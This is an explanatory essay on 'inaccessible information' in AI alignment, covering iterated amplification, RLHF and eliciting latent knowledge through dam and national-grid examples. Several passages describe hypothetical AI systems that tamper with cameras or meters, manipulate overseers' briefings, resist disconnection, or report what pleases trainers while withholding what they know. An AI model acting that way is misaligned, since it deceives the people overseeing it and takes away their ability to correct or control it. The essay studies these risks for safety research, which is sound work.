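# Inaccessible information in AI training: why judgments about long-run flourishing may be impossible to elicit from a model

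## How models learn from human judgment, and what iterated amplification adds

Inaccessible information is a term from AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. It covers facts that a model may use internally but that its trainers can neither check themselves nor elicit by training the model on facts they can check. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, introduced the term in June 2020. In the discussion that followed, he singled out the question of the extent to which an action leaves people well placed to flourish over the long term. He thought the answer might be inaccessible, which would make it a hard case for iterated amplification, his proposal for training systems that surpass their trainers.

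### What a training signal does to a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a program runs the model on an example, measures the error in the output, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce that error, and moves them all a little. If L(θ) is the model's error when its parameters are θ, one training step replaces θ with θ − ε∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the error rises with each parameter and ε is a small step size. Training a large model repeats this step a very large number of times.

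The training signal is the score, label or reward that determines which outputs training favours. The evaluator is the person, group or program whose judgment supplies that signal. The signal usually depends only on the model's outputs, so two models that give the same outputs on every training example earn the same score, even if they produce those outputs in different ways. A trainer therefore cannot work out from the score what is happening inside either model.

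The first stage of training a language model needs no judge. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text, and training compares the prediction with the actual token. Predicting well often means estimating things that never appear in the data.

Suppose a factory machine is equally likely to be sound or worn, and a predictor has access only to the parts it makes. A sound machine makes a bad part 10% of the time, and a worn one 50% of the time, so the chance that the first part is bad is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. If that part is bad, the chance that the machine is worn rises from 50% to 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%, and the chance that the next part is bad rises from 30% to about 43%. A predictor that uses the first part to update its estimate of the machine's condition will therefore outperform one that always predicts 30%, even though it was only asked to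 predict parts.

The same arithmetic works for any process that moves between a fixed set of hidden states. Let b be the list of probabilities the predictor assigns to those states, which researchers call the belief state. Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits the symbol x and moves to state j. After the predictor sees x, its new belief state is bT(x) divided by the sum of the entries in bT(x). That sum is also the probability the predictor should have given to x beforehand, so one calculation gives both the prediction and the new estimate of the hidden state.

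Language models seem to do something close to this. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-source models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 artificial processes with hidden states. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that estimates a chosen quantity from a model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probes recovered the correct belief state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be perfect), while probes for shuffled belief states recovered almost nothing. When the researchers overwrote the relevant activity with an unrelated belief state, the models' predictions got much worse, which suggests that the models were using the belief state to make them. In most cases, a readout fitted to the internal activity also predicted the next letter better than the model's own final output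 did, so some of what the model had worked out was missing from its output. However, the strings were artificial, and the team had picked them partly because the models predicted them well. Some of the effects were also weak or missing in the smallest model.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) gives a more natural example, a model trained only to predict the next character in records of real chess games. The model still developed an internal representation of the board and an estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen could edit both, and raising the skill estimate increased the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

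The case that worries alignment researchers is still hypothetical. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. If one of the actions is to tamper with the camera, the model can predict the footage correctly only if something inside it reflects the tampering, but it outputs only predicted footage. When researchers say that a model "knows" such a thing, they need only mean that an internal quantity tracks the fact and the outputs depend on it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get excellent forecasts, but they don't get whatever the model uses internally in place of a theory of gravity.

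### Why people supply the signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts training signals by their source. A signal is algorithmic if a program can score the result, as in Go, and human if a person has to demonstrate the task or judge the result, as in labelling an image. Most useful tasks have no algorithmic signal, and for some, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, people can't provide one either. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale".

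The best-known way of using a human signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it arose mainly as a method for problems whose goals are hard to specify. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. The model could bluntly tell him to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, or it could start by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful. A program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct, but it has no comparable way to check which of those replies is better, so developers ask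 people. For mathematics and code, developers now add a further stage of training that uses automatic checks.

Learning from human judgment assumes that people can tell good work from bad. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that once a system's work exceeds people's ability to evaluate it, their feedback risks rewarding answers that only look good, including misleading and flattering ones. Christiano and colleagues gave an earlier example in the amplification paper. Long-term benefit to society is very hard to measure, while users' reported satisfaction is easy to measure and correlates with it up to a point. A system that maximizes reported satisfaction may end up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

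Waiting to see how things turn out is a poor alternative. To learn which transit designs serve a city well in the long run, a trainer would have to wait about ten years for each batch of results.

### The amplification loop

Christiano's way round the problem is to let the person call on the model itself for help. A person who could not judge a large question alone may manage it with several copies of the current model as assistants. One round goes like this:

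1. A person takes a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person reads those answers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
4. A training process produces a new model that imitates the result. Given the original question, it outputs the combined answer directly, without any splitting.

The new model then replaces the old one, and the person moves on to harder questions. The first three steps are the amplification, and the fourth is called distillation. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, explains the need for distillation. A person with many helpers makes much better decisions than a single copy of the model, but takes far more time and resources. A model that imitates those decisions can make them quickly and with fewer resources.

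The same summary compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible continuations finds better moves than the neural network would pick on its own, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have chosen. An important difference is that amplification has no outside score, whereas the rules of Go determine who won. What counts as a good answer in amplification is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

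At first the model is useless, and the person can answer only questions small enough to handle alone. The model learns to copy those answers. With the model's help, the person can then answer slightly bigger questions, the model learns to copy those answers too, and the cycle repeats. If the person always asked k subquestions and the imitation were perfect, the model after n rounds would match the joint work of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people, each doing one small piece. With five subquestions and ten rounds, that is about 2.4 million people. Real imitation is imperfect, so this figure is an upper limit, but its size helps explain why anyone would expect such a simple procedure to produce a capable model.

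Iterated amplification depends on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states. A person who cannot do the whole task must still be able to identify its smaller parts, and must be able to do very small instances of it. OpenAI's example is defending a computer network. A person can divide that task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the smallest scale, a person can tell whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

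### A dam, in two rounds

Suppose a town has to decide whether to dam its river. At first, the model can answer only questions that a person with the right document could settle in a few minutes, because those are the ones people have shown it how to answer.

In round one the person asks how much flood damage a dam would prevent in an average year, and leaves the decision for later. She splits the question into three parts and gives them to copies of the model that have different records. The copy with the gauge records answers that the river floods once in ten years. The copy with the insurance claims answers that a flood costs about $4 million, and the copy with the engineers' report answers that the reservoir would prevent three quarters of that damage. She multiplies 0.1 by $4 million by 0.75 and gets $300,000 a year. By the same method she puts the yearly cost of the dam at $250,000,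 and finds that twelve farming households would lose their land under the water. She and her colleagues do this for many other towns and rivers, since one case is not enough to learn from. Training on the results gives a second model, which can answer questions of this size without splitting them up.

In round two, she asks whether the town should build the dam. She splits this into questions that took a whole round of splitting to answer before, namely how much the dam would save, how much it would cost, and who would lose by it. Copies of the second model now answer directly that it would save $300,000 a year, cost $250,000 a year, and harm twelve households. The town would gain $50,000 a year, but twelve families would lose their farms, and arithmetic can't settle whether the gain justifies the loss. She decides that the town should build only if it can resettle the families on terms they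 accept. Training then produces a third model that imitates answers like this one, including her way of weighing money against farms. A third round might ask which of several valleys in the region should get a dam first.

Christiano and colleagues described how to break down a comparison of two transit designs in the same way, starting with usefulness, cost and risk and working down to details like average waiting times and the price of comparable projects. They noted that combining the answers requires value judgments, and hoped the model would learn these along with the facts. They also argued that breaking down the task need not be efficient, because even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn by imitating that better performance.

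Their experiments covered only small algorithmic puzzles, with a program in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split up questions like the dam. Some questions seem hard to split. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a case in which handing out subtasks helped with factual and reading questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but splitting the question lost what the judge needed to know, which was whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

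In debate, a related proposal from 2018, two models take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a person reads the exchange and judges it. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difference from amplification is that the debaters answer the subquestions themselves while each defends a side, whereas amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of the model.

The dam question was an easy case because every branch ended in a gauge record, an insurance claim or an engineer's report. The person could also have asked whether the dam would leave the town's people better placed to flourish a century later. She could split that question too, into which industries will matter, who will hold power in the valley, and what later generations will wish they had kept. But it is much less clear what evidence could answer those subquestions. A model might even have a good estimate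 that no series of subquestions would reproduce, because it formed the estimate by trial and error while learning to predict other things. Christiano suggested that some judgments, especially those about long-run flourishing, may be like this and never enter the loop.

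## When a fact is accessible to training

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) defines a fact as accessible if trainers can reach it by checking it directly, by transfer from other accessible facts, or by a combination of the two. All other facts are inaccessible. For example, trainers can use gauge records to check a claim about a town's past floods, but not a claim about how the town will fare over the next century.

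### Checking and transfer

Trainers can check a fact directly if they can test it themselves, using other accessible facts where necessary. Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next, which trainers can check by waiting for her to speak. If they can run randomized experiments, they can also get probabilistic evidence about what she would do in other circumstances, but only in circumstances they can create.

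Some facts are much harder to check than others, so checkability is a matter of degree. Christiano set this aside and asked only whether trainers could test something even once during training. This low bar suits his argument because he was looking for facts that no accurate training signal reaches, and a single test, however expensive, gives trainers one accurate score. Learning well from very few scores is also hard, but that is a problem of cost. Spending more on labelling won't help if trainers can't test a fact even once.

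Trainers must also be able to run the test during training. They can't if the result takes ten years to arrive, though they might still get the answer by transfer.

Transfer happens when a model trained on some facts also gets others right. In Christiano's account, if the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y, then Y is accessible too. He thought this would happen fairly often, because a simple model that outputs X can probably output other things as well. For example, if the simplest model that predicts the next day's events is an accurate physical simulation, trainers could run the same simulation for a month or a year. Christiano called this transfer "kind of dicey" and said he didn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

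### What "closed under" means

Under the full definition, information is accessible if it belongs to the smallest set closed under checking and transfer. A set is closed in this sense if it contains everything trainers can check using facts in the set and everything that transfers from those facts.

The definition needs closure because the two routes can build on each other. Suppose trainers can read a river gauge at a bridge and train a model to predict its readings, and the simplest accurate model turns out to be a simulation of the whole river that gives the water level for any place and date. The model then gives the correct level at an upstream bend that never had a gauge, so that level is accessible by transfer. If a farmer claims that his field by the bend flooded on a certain night, the trainers can compare the level at the bend with the height of the field. His claim is therefore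 accessible by checking, although the trainers couldn't have checked it from the bridge readings alone.

In symbols, let C(S) be the facts that trainers can check with the help of the facts in S, and let T(S) be the facts that transfer from S. Start with an empty set A₀, and let

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ C(Aₙ) ∪ T(Aₙ).

The first step adds whatever trainers can check without help, such as the gauge reading. Each later step adds what they can now check and what now transfers. A fact is accessible if some step adds it. The definition specifies the smallest closed set because the set of all facts is also closed, since there are no facts left to add. Without the word "smallest", anyone could make a fact accessible by choosing a closed set that includes it.

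### Alice's thoughts and other candidates

Christiano's example of inaccessible information is what Alice is thinking, while what she will say is accessible. Asking her doesn't settle what she is thinking, because her reply is also something she says. But a model may well need to represent her thoughts to predict her words. If she is hiding her annoyance with a colleague, a model that tracks the annoyance will better predict when her replies turn curt.

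Christiano listed nine more such pairs, which he called candidates because he had not proved that any of them fits the definition.

One pair contrasts what is on a person's financial statement with how much money she really has. Anyone can read the statement. But she cares about who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the money, and the statement could be wrong about both. She can test it by spending some of the money, but a successful $10 purchase doesn't show that the other $10,000 is there.

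Another pair contrasts what someone sees on a computer screen with whether the computer is compromised. An intruder who controls the computer may also control what it displays, so the hidden fact can interfere with the evidence. A year later, Christiano and colleagues described the same problem with a tampered camera.

It is easy to check tomorrow whether a machine has broken down, but damage to a component may be hard to observe. The worn factory machine from the previous section is a similar case. If an engineer could open the machine even once during training, the wear would count as checkable. The example therefore illustrates inaccessible information only if no available inspection would find the damage.

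Senators' votes are public, but most of the alliances and agreements behind them aren't. Training a model to predict votes would push it toward representing those agreements, since they help explain the votes.

Trainers can find out whether an argument convinces people by showing it to them. For some arguments, such as formal proofs, they can also check whether the argument is correct by having a program verify each step. For an argument about economic policy, they may only be able to check whether careful people find it convincing, and careful people are sometimes convinced by bad arguments.

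In each of these cases, the accessible fact is a sign or effect of the inaccessible fact that trainers want to learn. Which facts are accessible depends partly on the instruments available. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, described Alice's thoughts as inaccessible "at least currently" in its summary of the essay, which leaves open the possibility that someone will find a way to measure them.

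### The last mile

A model could represent Alice's thoughts and yet be unable to report them. Christiano's explanation is that predicting her behaviour may take almost all the work needed to describe her thoughts, but a "last mile" is still missing. Her annoyance might be a pattern spread over thousands of numbers inside the model, which later stages of the computation turn into predicted words such as "I'm fine". To produce the sentence "Alice is annoyed", the model would need extra machinery to translate the pattern into a description people can understand. Training on what Alice says never rewards the model for building that machinery, so the simplest good predictor leaves it out.

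Trainers can learn about Alice's thoughts indirectly by asking the model what she would say under different conditions, such as to a close friend or after a promise that nobody will repeat her answer. This could reveal a good deal, but the answers are still predictions of speech, and Alice may have thoughts she wouldn't voice under any conditions.

It may be possible to train a separate tool to turn what a model has worked out internally into an explicit answer. Balcells and colleagues did something like this when they fitted linear probes to language models to estimate a hidden state from the models' internal activity. They could fit the probes only because they had designed the artificial processes themselves and so knew the right answers. A commenter on Christiano's essay proposed a more general method. Trainers would choose a hidden fact, generate data from it, run the model on the data,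 and train a second model to recover the fact from what the first one computes. If they did this for a wide enough range of facts, the second model might learn to extract whatever the first one has worked out.

In Alice's case, the trainers could ask novelists to invent characters, write down what each character is thinking, and then write the dialogue. The second model would learn to report the characters' thoughts, and the trainers could score its reports against the novelists' notes. But it would learn about thoughts as novelists imagine them. Whether it was also right about the real Alice would depend on how well that learning transferred to her, which the trainers couldn't check.

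A fact that is inaccessible by this definition may still become accessible later. Christiano admitted that the name suggests otherwise, and cautioned readers against concluding yet that such facts can't be reached. He saw the main difficulty as training: a model trained to give plausible answers about these facts might learn to produce answers that please its trainers instead of answers that reflect what it had inferred.

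### Theories and intuitions

People also believe in things they can't observe because those beliefs help them predict what they can observe. Christiano used scientific theories as the standard example. Physicists infer that electrons exist from the behaviour of much larger objects, and sometimes the only evidence for a theory is that it has predicted well so far. A theory's claims can also mean nothing to an outsider. For example, a person can't wonder about the mass of the Higgs boson without knowing some of the theory behind it.

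He wasn't very worried about theories, though, because they are usually extremely simple. A physicist can write down the law of gravity in one line, and other people can learn it, derive predictions from it and test them. He was far more worried about knowledge that resembles intuition. People may be confident that an acquaintance dislikes them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. If asked why, they may have little to say except that they built up these intuitions over many years and the intuitions have mostly been right.

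A trained model's knowledge is probably more like a programmer's intuition than like the law of gravity. Training keeps whatever reduces the error and records no other reason for keeping it, so the model may estimate something very well without a derivation that anyone could inspect. Christiano noted that when hypotheses are this complicated, choosing the one that best fits the data starts to look a lot like machine learning. He thought people were then more likely to end up with hypotheses that they don't understand or that behave badly.

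The planetary model in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* is an intermediate case. The law of gravity is very simple, yet people can't read it off the model's parameters. If someone proposed the law, though, they could test it against observations of the planets. People can't test an intuition about a tower of cards this way, because it can't be put into a compact statement. They can only keep building towers and count how often the intuition is right.

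### Can anyone trust transfer?

In the comments on Christiano's essay, one reader asked why transfer should make anything accessible. The simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly might be one that tells its trainers whatever suits them, and its answers to uncheckable questions could then be false or misleading.

Christiano replied that he meant correct transfer. Neptune's weight is accessible only if a model trained on other facts outputs it correctly, so an answer of 100 kg would not count. He then weakened this to require that the model's answers give real evidence about the weight, and weakened it again to require that this evidence itself be accessible. He added that it was hard to be formal about any of this. The last version is circular, since it uses the word "accessible" to define accessibility.

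He also offered a sketch that he described as "more formal but less correct". It treats a question as a function f that takes a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, and returns the answer in that world. The function for Neptune's weight returns one number for the real world w and other numbers for worlds where the planet is heavier or lighter. A question f* can then become accessible in two ways:

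1. Given a claimed answer to f*, trainers can check it with the help of oracles for other accessible questions. An oracle is an imaginary device that always returns the right answer.
2. Trainers can find a way R of encoding questions, and a code r*, with the following property. Take the simplest map g that gives the right answer to every accessible question, so that g(R(f)) = f(w) for each of them. That same map also gives the right answer to f* when its input is r*, so that g(r*) = f*(w).

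The map g represents the trained model, and r* is a way of asking it the new question. If g is a simulation of the solar system that takes the names of a planet and a property, then the code "Neptune, weight" may work even though nobody trained the model on it.

Read literally, the second condition is too easy to meet. Suppose the question is whether Alice is happy, and the true answer is yes. Let r* be the code for some accessible question whose answer is also yes, such as whether she came to work today. Then g(r*) correctly answers the question about her happiness, so the condition holds. The same trick works for any yes-or-no question. To rule it out, the sketch would have to require that trainers can choose r* without already knowing the answer, and that they have some reason to think the code means what they intend. Christiano may have meant to cover this by writing that trainers "can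 find" the code, but he doesn't explain in the sketch how they would find it.

In the next reply, the commenter similarly argued that even under Christiano's definition, transfer wouldn't help much unless trainers knew it had worked. Without a strong guarantee, they would have to treat everything they got by transfer as suspect, because they couldn't tell correct transfer from incorrect. In a sense, even correctly transferred information would be inaccessible to them.

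The two were largely answering different questions. Christiano defines accessibility by what a training process would produce, so a fact can be accessible even if nobody is justified in relying on the answer. The commenter was asking what trainers would be justified in believing, which matters more to someone deciding whether to act on a model's advice. The commenter allowed that people might use transfer anyway and hope it works. People whose goals happened to transfer correctly would then have an advantage, but the commenter saw little reason to expect human values to be among those goals.

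### What the definition leaves open

Christiano acknowledged that his definition ignored many nuances. The most awkward is its reliance on the "simplest model". Elsewhere in the essay, he measures simplicity by the length of a description, separately from how much computation a model needs. But that length depends on the language used, which the essay doesn't specify. Ordinary training also doesn't search for the shortest description, and it isn't guaranteed to produce the simplest model that would perform equally well.

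*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* assumes that a model trained to predict the planets' positions has in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, because that is surely the most compact way to predict them far into the future. A commenter doubted this because people in ancient times already had models that predicted the positions of the stars. If the simplest model that fits the data is of the ancient kind, it contains circles and speeds but no masses, so no question can elicit the weight of Neptune from it. If the simplest model is Newtonian, the weight might transfer. Whether the fact is accessible may therefore depend on how many observations the trainers collected and on which kinds of formula count as short.

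The Alignment Newsletter's summary leaves out simplicity. It says information is accessible by transfer if a model trained on other accessible information "would successfully transfer to provide the information". This definition is easier to apply to real systems because it concerns the model that training would actually produce. It also makes accessibility depend on the details of training, so a fact might be accessible with one architecture or dataset but not another. It doesn't help with the commenter's worry, since trainers still need some way to tell whether the transfer succeeded.

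Another commenter questioned whether some of the supposedly inaccessible facts exist. A fact may be inaccessible because finding it out would take a lot of effort, or because the question has no single right answer. If it is truly impossible to tell what Alice is thinking, the commenter argued, then talk of what she is "really" thinking probably doesn't match reality very well. She may be partly annoyed and partly amused, and describe her state differently each time someone asks. There would then be no correct report for a model to transfer to, and people should want a description that is relevant and useful to them. This objection is weak for hidden damage in a machine component, because the damage either exists or doesn't. It is stronger for thoughts and feelings, and stronger still for whether a town is well placed to flourish, because people disagree about what flourishing is.

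## Why long-run flourishing fails both tests

Wei Dai, a reader of Christiano's essay, had trouble seeing how inaccessible information bears on iterated amplification and asked for examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. Christiano replied that if people use amplification to ask which action will put them in the best position to flourish over the long term, then in a sense the only inaccessible fact that matters is how good a position each action would put them in. He called this fact "potentially inaccessible" because it depends on other facts that may also be inaccessible: which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating the person asking or that person's physical environment.

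The question is about people's position, so it covers the means to a good life as well as the life itself. Dai and Christiano agreed that these means go beyond physical resources and include reputations, control of strategic locations, and technologies that take a long time to develop.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to hand its power grid to a program that would balance supply and demand, schedule repairs and buy electricity from abroad. The government can test much of this by running the program in one province. Over a two-year trial, the average customer's power cuts fall from 80 minutes a year to 50, and running costs fall by 4%. The energy minister also has an advisory model that has learned far more about the world than her staff have. She asks it whether the handover would leave the country well placed to flourish, and splits the question up as Christiano did.

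### The parts of the question

A technology's value depends on what comes after it. An automated manager might suit a network of large power stations and long transmission lines. If cheap household batteries take over, the country will have paid for the wrong network, and the engineers who could run the old one by hand may have retired. Nobody can check this without waiting decades. Trainers can check prices today, but Christiano's list of candidates distinguishes a company's market price from the real value of its intellectual property, and a model trained on prices learns what buyers will pay. Trainers could instead give the model what engineers knew in 1990 and score its guesses about which technologies had proved valuable by 2020. Whether that skill would carry over to the next thirty years depends on whether technologies keep succeeding for the same reasons, and automating a country's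 infrastructure may change those reasons.

The political part is hard to check because much of it concerns what people would do in a crisis. If the manager comes from a foreign supplier, the minister needs to know whether the supplier's government would cut off updates during a dispute. If the country imports power in cold winters, she needs to know whether its neighbour would keep exporting if it ran short itself. Officials can read the contracts, but they can't test in advance whether the parties would honour them in a war or a continental shortage.

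Old archives might help with transfer. Governments eventually release secret papers, so trainers could score a model on private understandings from fifty years ago that historians have since uncovered. However, the archives contain only what officials wrote down and their successors agreed to release. A model trained on them might become good at inferring understandings of that kind but miss those that nobody recorded.

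Manipulation is even harder to check for, because it may have compromised the judgment of the person checking. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

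In the grid example, the manager might write the briefings that ministers use to judge its performance. If every briefing opens with the savings and describes manual control as obsolete, ministers may come to think that taking the grid back would be absurd, and they may have respectable arguments for that view. Trainers could teach a model to recognize manipulation from exposed frauds and propaganda campaigns, but these are the cases that somebody noticed. Successful manipulation would be missing from the training data or appear there as honest persuasion.

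Christiano and colleagues thought their own methods probably couldn't handle this. They aimed for narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers to concrete, unambiguous questions that people already understand. People explain some events by causes they understand and treat the rest as chance. Narrow elicitation could reveal that a familiar explanation was false, but it couldn't distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. The team therefore decided not to ask the model about subtle manipulation and looked for other ways to make such manipulation unlikely.

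Camera footage of contented people doesn't prove that they are contented. Christiano and colleagues point out that the footage may not come from the camera, the camera may be facing a moving picture, the people may be actors, or tiny computers may be controlling some of their neurons. Independent sensors would help, and the team favoured having many. But they didn't want to rely on sensors alone, because a sophisticated enough AI might defeat them and because they thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI.

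Engineers could install their own meters across the grid and catch crude tampering with the control-room screens. But they might miss an attack like one that Christiano and colleagues describe, which exploits a fact about transistors that people don't know and corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The engineers could also stage break-ins that they understand and train the advisory model to report them. But this training would give the same reward to a model that reports all tampering and to one that reports only the tampering people could recognize.

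Doubts about the environment also make the other parts of the question uncertain. If the manager controls the meters, power cuts may not have fallen from 80 minutes to 50. If it shapes what officials read, they may be wrong about the neighbour's intentions.

### Knowledge that nobody can explain

Asking the advisory model for its reasons might also fail to give the minister's staff something they can check. Christiano thought the model's answers might depend on internal features that nobody has validated except by trial and error.

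Christiano and colleagues use AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into, as a comparison. They find it very plausible that training a more powerful successor would take far fewer resources than training a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Science and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's parameters, are different ways of acquiring knowledge, and there is no particular reason to expect them to yield the same knowledge for the same effort. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

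A model might learn about politics in the same way. One of the team's examples is a system that makes long-term predictions using unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. If the minister asked it whether the neighbouring president could be trusted, she would be asking about something it hadn't used in its forecast. The team was more worried about models whose internal workings don't correspond to any principles a person would recognize. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks more generally whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding.

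Suppose training has left the minister's advisory model with an internal quantity, q, that tends to be high when an institution is about to lose control of something it depends on. Nobody designed q. It developed because the training data included thousands of stories about companies, ministries and armies, and using q helped the model predict them. When the model considers the handover of the grid, q is high. If the staff ask why, there may be no argument for the model to give them, only q's good fit to past cases. If they could locate q inside the model, they could check how well it had predicted past losses of control, and its record might be excellent. But that record would include only losses of control that someone eventually noticed and wrote about. To rely on q for a national grid over the next thirty years, the staff would again have to trust that its accuracy transfers from the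 cases they can check to one they can't.

Suppose the handover would save $200 million a year, or $6 billion over thirty years, and losing control of the grid would cost $100 billion. The handover is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 6%. The staff guess that it is 2%, while q corresponds to 12%. If the risk is spread evenly over the thirty years and is the same in a trial as in full use, a two-year trial would pass without trouble 99.9% of the time at a 2% risk and 99.2% of the time at 12%. A clean trial would therefore shift the odds between the two figures by less than 1%. If the danger arises only in a crisis, or only once the whole country depends on the manager, the trial gives no evidence about it. The right decision therefore depends on q, which the model may have estimated well but her staff have almost no way of testing.

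### Why people care about facts they can't check

If people cared only about accessible facts, they could do without inaccessible ones. Christiano's example is someone who cares only about life expectancy. If life expectancy were accessible, that person could ask an AI system which actions would lead to the longest life and take them. The minister could likewise ask how to have the fewest minutes of power cuts and ignore everything else. Christiano thought that people actually care about more than this, and he gave several reasons.

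People generally care about what is happening, not just what appears to be happening. They don't want smiling faces on a camera if the people smiling are miserable. Christiano added that if hidden forces shape much of what goes on in the world, they will quite likely manipulate the visible indicators too. A minister who judged the handover by the outage figures alone would give the manager, or anyone who had broken into it, a reason to falsify them.

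People also care whether others are happy, not just whether they look happy. Christiano extended this concern to what goes on inside computers, where he thought a great deal might happen over the very long term. But people don't always want such facts to be accessible. One commenter wanted a model that could predict when they would need medical supplies, without anyone being able to query it for the commenter's thoughts.

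Distance in space or time is another reason. News reports give people some information about events 5,000 miles away, but people care about the events themselves. A government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren has even less evidence, because their lives have not yet affected anything it can observe.

Christiano also wanted people to actually reach the correct moral conclusions, not merely believe they had. This assumes that moral conclusions can be correct, which some philosophers deny. A weaker version of the goal does not need that assumption. Even someone who thinks that right and wrong are whatever people would settle on after careful reflection has to distinguish reflection from manipulation. If a generation came to love its automated manager because the manager chose what they read, they would not have reflected in the relevant sense, however satisfied they felt.

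For these reasons, Christiano was sceptical of any plan to find one accessible quantity that captures everything people care about and then optimize it. The case against such a plan is strongest when it comes to faked appearances, since almost everyone would object to a faked outage report. It is weaker for the very distant future, because people disagree about how much that future matters.

### What "impossible to elicit" can mean

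A judgment about flourishing could be impossible to elicit from a model because the model doesn't know the answer, because it knows but training can't make it give the answer, or because the question has no single answer in human concepts. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and Christiano's argument depends on some more than others.

If the model hasn't learned something, there is nothing to elicit. The advisory model might have no good estimate of what the supplier's government would do in a dispute. People can also overestimate what a model has learned. The commenter on *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* doubted that a model that predicts the motion of planets must contain Newton's laws. That doubt is reasonable, and it would apply to q if q turned out to be a coincidence in the training data. The commenter also claimed that a machine's calculation can't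 be translated into other terms as human thought can. This is too sweeping, since Karvonen could read the position of the pieces from inside a model trained only on chess records. Missing information would make the minister's decision harder, but it wouldn't give an advantage to a rival whose model lacked the same information.

Christiano's argument depends on cases in which the model knows something but training can't make it say so. Christiano and colleagues would claim that such a case has occurred only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that the model knows is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. In a more detailed version of these conditions, they also look for an internal feature that reliably tracks the fact and improves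 the model's performance by doing so.

Hidden tampering with the grid could meet these conditions. If the advisory model correctly predicts what the control-room screens will show after a takeover, including the faked readings, and still answers that the operators are in control, its answer leaves out information it has. The quantity q is a weaker case. It may track loss of control in companies and armies, but no country in the example has yet lost a grid this way, so it is hard to show that q also tracks loss of control over a grid.

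The commenter who doubted that Alice has definite thoughts for someone to read claimed that there is no single answer, and thought this the safe assumption whenever an answer seems truly impossible to find. Another commenter had observed that an instruction to respond honestly seldom determines what a speaker will say, because the speaker still has to choose which true statements to make, how precise to be, and which caveats to add.

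The objection that there is no single answer is a strong one against the minister's original question. A country with fewer power cuts and less ability to run its own grid is better off by some standards and worse off by others, and no fact inside the model settles how to weigh them. Christiano and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that asking a model how good the consequences of an action are is "way outside the scope" of narrow elicitation, and they proposed leaving such judgments to wiser people in the future. To evaluate the distant future, people may need concepts they don't yet have, for example to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, limits the goal to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous right answer that the model can already give.

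However, some answers can be plainly false even when the concept involved is vague. Christiano and colleagues give the example of someone who replaces a chair piece by piece with identical parts while its owner is looking away. People may argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be false to tell the owner that nothing had happened to it. The minister and her critics may never agree on what flourishing is, but they can agree on what it would mean for the operators to be unable to disconnect the manager. On most views of flourishing, that would be a serious loss. The argument therefore holds without a single correct verdict on the country's future, as long as there is at least one definite fact that the model knows, that training can't bring out, and that is important enough to change the decision.

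It is much less certain how often such facts exist, because making a question more definite often makes it easier to check. The operators could test whether they can disconnect the manager by trying it on a quiet Sunday in April. But success wouldn't show that they could do it during a shortage in January, because someone might have arranged for the manager to resist only then.

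## Replacing the long-run question with nearer ones

The energy minister could ask which option leaves the country safe and influential in a year, rather than which is best for its long-run flourishing. Nobody knows what later generations will want from the grid, but they will probably do better if they are alive, prosperous and free to change course. Other people could decide later how to use the influence, which Christiano calls flexible for this reason. He thought it plausible that people could manage without knowing what they want in the long run, as long as their AI systems gathered flexible influence for them as effectively as other systems gathered it for other goals.

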